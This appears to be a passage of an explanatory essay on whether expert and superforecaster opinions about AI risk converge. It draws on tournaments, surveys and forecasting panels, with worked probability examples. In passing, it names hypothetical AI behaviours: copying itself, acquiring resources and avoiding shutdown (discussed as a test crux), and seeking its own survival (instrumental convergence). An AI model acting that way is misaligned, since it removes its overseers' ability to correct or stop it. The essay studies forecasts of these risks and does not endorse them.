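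Such scores are harder to get when outcomes take decades or happen only once, as with many questions about AI. They also measure how well a person judges across many cases, so someone has to decide whether a new case is comparable to the earlier ones. If the next drug is the first of its kind, Ruth can say that her record on the other twenty is barely relevant, and Karl will have to argue that the new drug is similar enough to them for her record to count.

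## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk shared their evidence?

Karl could check Ruth's forecasts for twenty earlier drugs, but nobody has a track record of forecasting whether AI will destroy humanity. Researchers can still ask people who disagree about this to explain their reasons to each other, and see whether their probabilities change. Since 2022 they have tried this in a tournament, a small collaboration between opponents, and a survey in which experts could revise their answers after reading other people's.

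### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part. Eighty were superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on earlier forecasting questions, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works badly for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and earlier events that could stand in for the distant one are hard to find. The institute therefore also rewarded people for writing persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The forecasters worked in teams through four stages of discussion and could revise their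 forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The table shows where they ended up. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| By 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months of discussion, the median expert's odds on extinction from AI were still about eight times the median superforecaster's. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither group had persuaded the other much. The experts also thought extinction from nuclear weapons and from biological threats was more likely than the superforecasters did, but the difference was much larger for AI.

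The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which gives little reason to trust one group over the other about 2100.

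These forecasts are now four years old. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel of experts a similar question about an AI-caused catastrophe, and they gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2100 (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). Because the panel was different, the lower figure doesn't show that the original experts changed their minds.

Some readers of the tournament's results doubted that the two groups had really exchanged their evidence. One participant said that the teams wrote fewer comments and messages as the months went by. Another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many forecasters had never heard the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. If these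 critics were right, more time and better advocates might have produced more agreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested this in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Eleven participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers picked them for having written good reasons for their forecasts and worked well with others. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the researchers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The search for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy,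 the foundation that paid for the study.

The sceptics first read essays on AI risk. Then everyone debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

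The participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world's annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Probability of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
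| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' median forecasts fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but persuasion probably explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they were encouraged by how governments and the public were responding to AI. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability to AI taking control without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

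If everyone had treated the political response as good news, the gap could also have narrowed by nearly five percentage points without bringing people's odds proportionally closer. A likelihood ratio of 3/4 would have lowered one person's probability from 25% to 20% and another's from 0.10% to 0.075%, but the first person's odds would still have been 333 times the second's.

The sceptics' median rose slightly, so the ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from 333 to about 208. This suggests a little convergence, but the median of eleven forecasts is just the sixth highest, so a few people changing their forecasts could account for the whole change. One concerned participant, for example, moved from 25% to 20%, as the group's median did, because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

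Forecasts also varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. By the end, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 2%, close to the 2.4% given by the least worried member of the concerned group. The most worried sceptic's odds were about 20,000 times those of the least worried sceptic, a much larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians.

The gap between the groups also depended on what they were forecasting. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%, so the concerned group's odds were about 47 times the sceptics'. On a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% and 40%. The sceptics thought AI might well lead to one of these outcomes, but mostly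 after 2100.

### How much could a crux help?

The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, which the study defined as questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would change a person's estimated probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions, and about an hour on each of the four that looked most promising.

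For each question, they gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of catastrophe if it was. The researchers worked out the probability if the answer was no from

P(catastrophe) = P(yes) × P(catastrophe | yes) + P(no) × P(catastrophe | no)

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Sceptics said they would take such a demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

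The figure is so small partly for a mathematical reason. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%, because the average of her possible future estimates has to equal her present one. A very surprising event could still change her estimate a lot, but she must think such an event unlikely.

Finding a question that both sides expect to bring them together is also harder than it seems. Suppose Ruth thinks an AI catastrophe has a 25% chance of happening and Karl thinks it has a 0.1% chance, about where the two groups began. They agree that a certain question has a 50% chance of being answered yes. A yes would move Ruth to 35% and Karl to 0.18%, and a no would move them to 15% and 0.02%. The gap would be 34.8 points after a yes and 15 after a no, which averages 24.9, the same as the gap they have now. The average gap would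 also stay the same for any other question if they agreed on how likely each answer was, unless one of the answers would put Karl above Ruth, in which case the average gap would be larger.

They can therefore expect a question to bring them closer only if they disagree about the answer. The next table gives an invented example.

| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is yes | 80% | 20% |
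| Probability of catastrophe if yes | 29% | 0.30% |
| Probability of catastrophe if no | 9% | 0.05% |

Karl expects the answer to be no, which would bring Ruth down to 9%, so he expects the gap to shrink from 24.9 points to 12.9 on average. Ruth expects the answer to be yes, which would raise Karl only to 0.3%, so she expects a gap of 24.8 points. Both expectations are coherent.

In the study, the two groups mostly had different cruxes. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about research into keeping AI under human control, while questions about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI mattered more to the sceptics. Near-term economic effects, though often raised in this debate, were not a strong crux for either group.

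The two sides may also have imagined different events when they answered the same question. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person might picture one that holds out against a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a laboratory test that meets the definition only on a technicality. Their probabilities would then be for different events, and if the answer turned out to be yes in 2030, they could still disagree about whether what happened should count.

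The 5% figure is a forecast of how participants would change their minds, and they may do so more or less than they predicted. It also covers only one question at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened together, so we can't add up the results for each question to find how much closer their views might be by 2030.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

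In late 2025, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a larger exchange that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This should remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question and leave the genuine ones. Anonymity also gives people less reason to defer to a famous colleague.

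The experts answered in September, October and November 2025. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Between rounds, they received histograms of the ratings, other experts' comments, and summaries of those comments.

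Comments on the risk that AI pursues goals in conflict with human ones varied widely. One expert predicted that by 2030 AI models could complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own and carry out sustained cyberattacks. Another replied that any harm would come from human values built into the model, because AI has no goals of its own. At least some experts read and argued with each other's comments. One was surprised that so few colleagues thought the arts and recreation sector highly vulnerable to toxic content, and pointed them to a Reuters investigation of chatbots.

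At the end, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, if governments and companies took no new measures. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%. These figures are not comparable with the tournament's, because here an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion.

Saeri and colleagues did not report how the spread of opinion changed between rounds, so their results don't show whether the exchange narrowed it. They do say that experts still disagreed sharply at the end about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

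The published 95% confidence intervals measure uncertainty about the average answer, so they get narrower as more experts answer, even if the experts still disagree. For dangerous capabilities, the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. About 120 experts said they knew about this risk. If all of them rated it, an interval of that width implies that their individual probabilities had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is more than the average.

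The study reports more agreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks. Experts rated vulnerability from 1 to 5, and Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it (60% is the threshold in the main text, but the supplement gives 50%). By this standard, experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5, but only 14% of those with a median of 3.

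Some of that difference comes from how medians work. The median can be 5, the top of the scale, only if more than half the experts chose 5, so ratings with that median always pass the 50% test and come close to passing the 60% one. A median of 3 doesn't require half the experts to choose 3. Experts may well agree more about extreme cases, but by less than the percentages suggest.

Even a comparison between rounds would need care. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Fifty-eight of the 272 experts also did not complete all three rounds. If people with unusual opinions were more likely to drop out, the spread of answers would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers should be able to check for this by following only the 214 experts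 who finished.

### Had the participants really shared their evidence?

Many AI experts may never have come across the arguments that worry their colleagues. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, or roughly ten people, were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with various claims about AI risk.

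The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. One such concept was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Sixty-three per cent of the experts had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but that can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Safety researchers were less familiar with some of the harder concepts in machine learning.

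So the experts in Field's survey did not all have the same evidence, and better communication might remove some of their disagreement. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but the correlation could also arise because people who already worry are more likely to read about it. Anyone who chooses a career in AI safety will pick up its vocabulary, and most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship. Knowing the term is also an imperfect sign of knowing the argument, since an engineer could have thought about whether an AI would resist being switched off without hearing the term. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, so the respondents may not represent AI experts generally.

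The 2023 collaboration is better evidence on whether learning the arguments changes people's minds, because it followed the same people while they learned. Afterwards, members of each group could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms that side used. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, but their median forecast had risen by only 0.02 percentage points, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't be the main reason they were unconvinced.

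But the researchers had recruited the sceptics from people whose forecasts were still below 1% in the tournament, so the group excluded anyone whom the tournament's arguments had persuaded to go higher. An engineer who had never thought about the subject might respond differently to 80 hours of reading and discussion, so the collaboration doesn't rule out that unfamiliarity explains part of the pattern in Field's survey.

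The exchange was also lopsided. The sceptics received essays and briefings from people who worried about AI, and spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no comparable reading for that group. The study was therefore a thorough test of whether hearing more about AI risk would change sceptics' minds, but a weaker test of whether hearing more from sceptics would change the minds of the concerned group.

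People can also summarise an argument without having the evidence behind it. Both groups could write that killing every human being would be very hard. A superforecaster may believe it because she has seen many alarming predictions fail, and she cannot pass on all that experience. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Some participants said that the other group still misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

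### What the remaining gap can reveal about priors

The participants in the collaboration discussed their forecasts and reasons for eight weeks, but their forecasts stayed far apart. One reading, based on Aumann's theorem about people who share a prior, is that they must have started from different priors or doubted each other's judgement, unless they had failed to tell each other something important.

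The two groups seem to have doubted each other's judgement. One sceptic complained that the concerned group spent too much time with like-minded people, imagining scenarios based on theories that would have little bearing on reality. Hanson argued that people need a claim like this, about where the other side's opinions came from, to keep different priors. The concerned group could have made a similar claim about forecasters whose accurate records came mostly from questions about the next year or two.

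The lack of convergence is weaker evidence against Savage, because his theorem requires new observations and agreement on their likelihoods. The participants mostly exchanged arguments, and two months of news could provide little evidence about what AI would do by 2100. They also disagreed about how much weight to give theoretical arguments, so the same essay could have a large likelihood ratio for one reader and a ratio close to 1 for another. The study leaves open whether decades of evidence could remove the differences that remained after eight weeks of discussion.

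The study also cannot show how common such differences are, because the researchers chose only people from opposite ends of the range of opinion. With 22 participants, they could describe these people's disagreement in detail but could not estimate how experts in general would respond to the same discussions. They also had no comparison group that made forecasts over the same two months without talking to the other side, so they had to rely on participants' own accounts of whether the debate or the news had changed their forecasts.

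Social pressure makes movement in either direction harder to interpret. A participant who has spent two months arguing the sceptics' case may be reluctant to break with them, and an expert who sees that her rating is far from everyone else's may change it just to avoid standing out. Anonymity reduces the pressure from colleagues, but a histogram of the ratings still shows people where the majority is.

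Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. They thought this was most likely because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information, though some might simply follow their friends. The first response is reasonable, but it can mislead a group. If one respected sceptic became worried after seeing a test result, and ten others became worried because she had, an outsider might count eleven independent judgements even though only one person had looked at the test.

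## Have forecasts about AI drawn closer as evidence accumulated?

The sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration spent only eight weeks together and mostly exchanged arguments. Since then, anyone who follows AI has seen three years of new models, test results and company accounts. If evidence brings opinions together, people's forecasts about AI should be closer together now than they were in 2022.

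Comparing medians from different surveys isn't enough to show whether forecasts have drawn closer, because the respondents may differ in more than the evidence they have seen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median probability of about 50% that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The audience had seen two more years of evidence, but people who go to an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, can also move without anyone changing their mind, because members join and leave.

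A better test is to ask the same people the same question at different times and measure how far apart their answers are each time. Even then, the gap between forecast dates can mislead. Suppose Ruth expects human-level AI in 10 years and Karl in 40, and news of progress leads both to halve their estimates. The gap falls from 30 years to 15, but Karl still expects to wait four times as long as Ruth. Gaps between probabilities can mislead in the same way, as Ruth's and Karl's log-odds showed.

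### Dates for human-level AI

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The same researcher has led all four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group did not publish its 2024 results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, compares them with the earlier results.

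| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved 19 years earlier over the eight years. Most of the change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, one before ChatGPT's release and one after. But these figures summarise the whole group, so they don't show whether individual researchers' forecasts drew closer together.

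The people who answered also changed from one survey to the next. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 people who had published in 2023, and about 10% replied. Some of them may have been new to the field and more optimistic about it from the start. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but this doesn't rule out a change in respondents between surveys. The 2024 survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. It was conducted in December 2024, so it can't show how anyone responded to the events of 2025 and 2026.

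The wording of the question affects the answers even more than the year in which it is asked. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the forecast was 2098, 56 years later than the date for high-level machine intelligence. That gap is nearly three times as large as the whole change since 2016. The two dates ought to be close, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the dates are so far apart.

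The Forecasting Research Institute uses a different definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be available to buy and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

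In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, with the experts giving a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The 2039 and 2065 dates show how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree.

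The difference between the AI Impacts survey's date of 2042 and the LEAP survey's date doesn't show that experts became more sceptical. Different people answered the two surveys, and the LEAP date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists. With that chance included, someone who held all the median expert's views would not give AGI an even chance until about 2058.

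In October 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written about AI or machine learning. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of those polled, 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll. More than half thought reaching AGI required a fundamental breakthrough.

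All these researchers could try the same AI systems, so those who disagreed about whether AGI existed were disagreeing about the present. They may have had different ideas of what counts as a wide range of tasks, or of how reliably a system has to perform them. The definition also helps explain why two thirds of them expected AGI by 2031, while the median LEAP expert expected it around the middle of the century. Matching a well-trained person on many tasks is much easier than beating nearly all professionals in every desk job. But the poll was small and the two groups were different, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both had used the same definition.

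### One panel, asked twice

LEAP comes closest to the test we need because the same people have answered one of its questions twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, members of its panel forecast how much AI would have affected society by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, as a technology of the century, agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10.

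| Average level expected for AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all moved their forecasts in the same direction, but by different amounts. The gap between the experts and the superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The experts' lead over the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the superforecasters' lead doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

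The superforecasters may have moved furthest because the evidence surprised them most. The public may have moved less because they followed the news about AI less closely. If so, they didn't share the experts' evidence, and their growing distance from the experts doesn't show that shared evidence fails to produce agreement. Or they may have seen the same news but thought it mattered less for society. The averages don't distinguish between these explanations.

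About 15% of the panel raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and the rest changed it by one level or less. There is some sign that the forecasts drew closer, since the share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But these shares don't reflect how confident the experts were, and the other 47% could have moved further apart. The levels are also defined loosely enough that two experts could both choose level 8 and expect very different things from AI.

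*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used a better measure of disagreement. It divided the variation in the experts' forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and the differences between people, and found that each accounted for about half of the total. For example, if every expert's forecast of some percentage had a standard deviation of 10 points, and their central estimates also had a standard deviation of 10 points, each source would contribute a variance of 100, half of the total of 200.

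If the institute published the variance between people each time it repeated a question, we could see whether the experts were converging. The proportion of the total variance that comes from differences between people wouldn't be enough alone. If new evidence reduced both standard deviations in the example to 5 points, that proportion would still be half, although the experts had come much closer together.

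### When the questions resolved

Some forecasts have come due since 2022, so we can also check their accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both did worse than a forecast of 50% would have. Under the squared-distance rule, the penalty is 0.84 for the experts, 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. If this were the only question that had resolved, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. But across all the questions in the institute's follow-up, the two groups did about equally well.

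That result is also relevant to the forecasts of extinction, because the experts had given it a much higher probability than the superforecasters had. If people who were more worried about AI had been much better or worse at forecasting the next three years, one group should probably have scored clearly higher than the other. But the groups also differed in other ways. For example, the superforecasters' general skill may have made up for knowing less about AI. We also can't tell from the comparison whether the most accurate people within each group were more worried than their colleagues.

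In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, who writes about AI, had made some of the forecasts himself as a member of LEAP. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. A reader who assumed that anything these leaders predicted within six months would take six to eighteen months would have done quite well.

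| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

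Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most other people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by equal steps, although a system that has doubled its score from 2% to 4% may soon double it again. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

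Todd's comparison is informal, and he chose the questions and scored the results himself, which could have biased it. The four errors in the same direction are also much weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because if AI improves faster than expected, it will beat forecasts on maths, programming and revenue together. Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

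The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, came closer than most in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which over eighteen months would leave the world two to five months behind it. Revenue is ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion. The scenario described the course of events the group thought most likely, in which AGI arrived before the date by which the group gave it an even chance. A small delay therefore doesn't count strongly against its members' views.

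In the December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems with million-dollar prizes, until about 2054. Less than a year later, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040 or help substantially in solving one. Helping is easier than solving, so the wording probably explains part of the difference. The LEAP experts also disagreed widely with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them gave 30% and another quarter gave 81%, so the second group's odds were about ten times the first's.

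In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems. Todd thinks it is probably correct, but says that formal validation could take several years. If mathematicians confirm it, the experts who said 30% and those who said 81% will agree on that question, but their other forecasts may not move closer together. Someone who thought AI was unlikely to solve such problems could decide that mathematics is unusually easy for machines because they can check proofs, and leave her other forecasts unchanged.

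Recent forecasts suggest that people agree more about the near future than about later years. In the spring of 2026, LEAP members predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But when they predicted the year AI would manage 8-hour tasks, the medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Ruth and Karl's forecasts about a coin showed the same pattern.

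The close agreement about 2026 didn't make the forecasts accurate. While the survey was still open and more than seven months of the year remained, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or something comparable, such as a permanent and severe loss of human power. The question has no time limit. Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

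The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from one to the next when only a few people change their answers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave an answer of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

According to the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of the researchers in 2024 put the probability at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The odds at the upper quartile are 33 times those at the lower one, so even the middle half of the answers covers a very wide range. We would need the quartiles from earlier surveys, preferably of the same people, to know whether this range has narrowed.

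LEAP hasn't yet published a second set of answers to its question about catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, so its answers can't show a trend either. But in May and June 2026 it asked its experts how their forecasts depended on the speed of AI progress up to 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

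| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures suggest that agreement about capabilities would remove only part of the disagreement about risk. If someone with the median expert's views went from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress, her probability of a catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 2% to 10%. That multiplies her odds by about five, much less than the factor of 33 between the quartiles in the AI Impacts survey, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys asked different people different questions. In their written reasons, LEAP forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress would raise the risk, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments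 to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Time alone will do little to settle which forecasters are right. Suppose Ruth gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and Karl gives 0.08%. If 2030 ends without one, Ruth gave that outcome a 99% chance and Karl gave it 99.92%. The likelihood ratio of Ruth's view to Karl's is 0.99, so an onlooker should hardly change her opinion of which of them was right.

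Smaller disasters are more informative because people expect some to happen. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. The superforecasters, who had been the less worried group in the tournament, were slightly more pessimistic than the experts here. Such an event would settle this question, but not whether a catastrophe a million times worse had become more likely.

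In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also began to publish regular forecasts by AI models. The first forecasts from four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The institute can repeat the questions as often as it likes, so this may become the most frequently updated series of forecasts on AI risk. But it uses the four highest-scoring models available, with no more than one from each family, and newer models will replace the current ones, so the range may narrow because the models have changed.

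### Which opinions have converged?

The best evidence of convergence comes from the LEAP question about AI's effects by 2040, on which the gap between the average forecasts of experts and superforecasters halved in nine months. However, this is only one question over a short period, and the public moved further away from both groups. Researchers as a group have greatly changed their forecasts for the date of human-level AI, all in one direction, but the published figures don't show whether they have moved closer together. Opinions about catastrophe still varied very widely in 2024, and there isn't enough data to say whether the range has changed since 2022.

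These forecasts probably haven't all converged at the same rate. New results on maths, programming and revenue arrive every few months, and people who expect fast progress give them quite different probabilities from people who expect slow progress. Savage expected opinions to converge under conditions much like these. There is almost no direct evidence of this kind about catastrophe, so forecasts of it depend on what people think rapid progress would lead to.

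The institute could answer the question fairly easily for both kinds of forecast, because it already has a panel that returns for each survey. It would only need to repeat its questions about AGI and catastrophe every year and publish the quartiles for the people who answered every time.

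## Which prior judgements divide experts on AI?

Advanced AI will differ in some respect from everything people have built, so anyone who predicts what it will do has to decide which past cases it resembles. Two groups published very different answers in April 2025. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project extrapolated the recent growth in AI's abilities to a point where AI systems do AI research themselves.

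Their dispute looks like a case of Hesse's argument from the next instance. This comparison is an interpretation, since Hesse wasn't writing about AI and neither group relies on her argument.

### Two kinds of past case

Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that people can use in almost every part of the economy. They think its effects, like those of earlier general-purpose technologies, will depend mainly on how fast people adopt it and so will build up gradually. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

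Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept the comparison up to a point, but they think it fails once there is "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can just as well, but faster and cheaper. When a machine takes over one task, people can usually move to another, but a strong AGI could learn the other task too. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they dispute six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that progress has strict speed limits.

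Both groups know that electricity can't do research. Narayanan and Kapoor think this difference from AI won't speed up progress much, because AI could become capable of research only through long use in the real world. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think the difference matters more than all the similarities, because an AI that did research could speed up its own improvement. Both groups could accept every detail of electricity's history and still disagree about whether AI is relevantly similar.

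### What both groups expect

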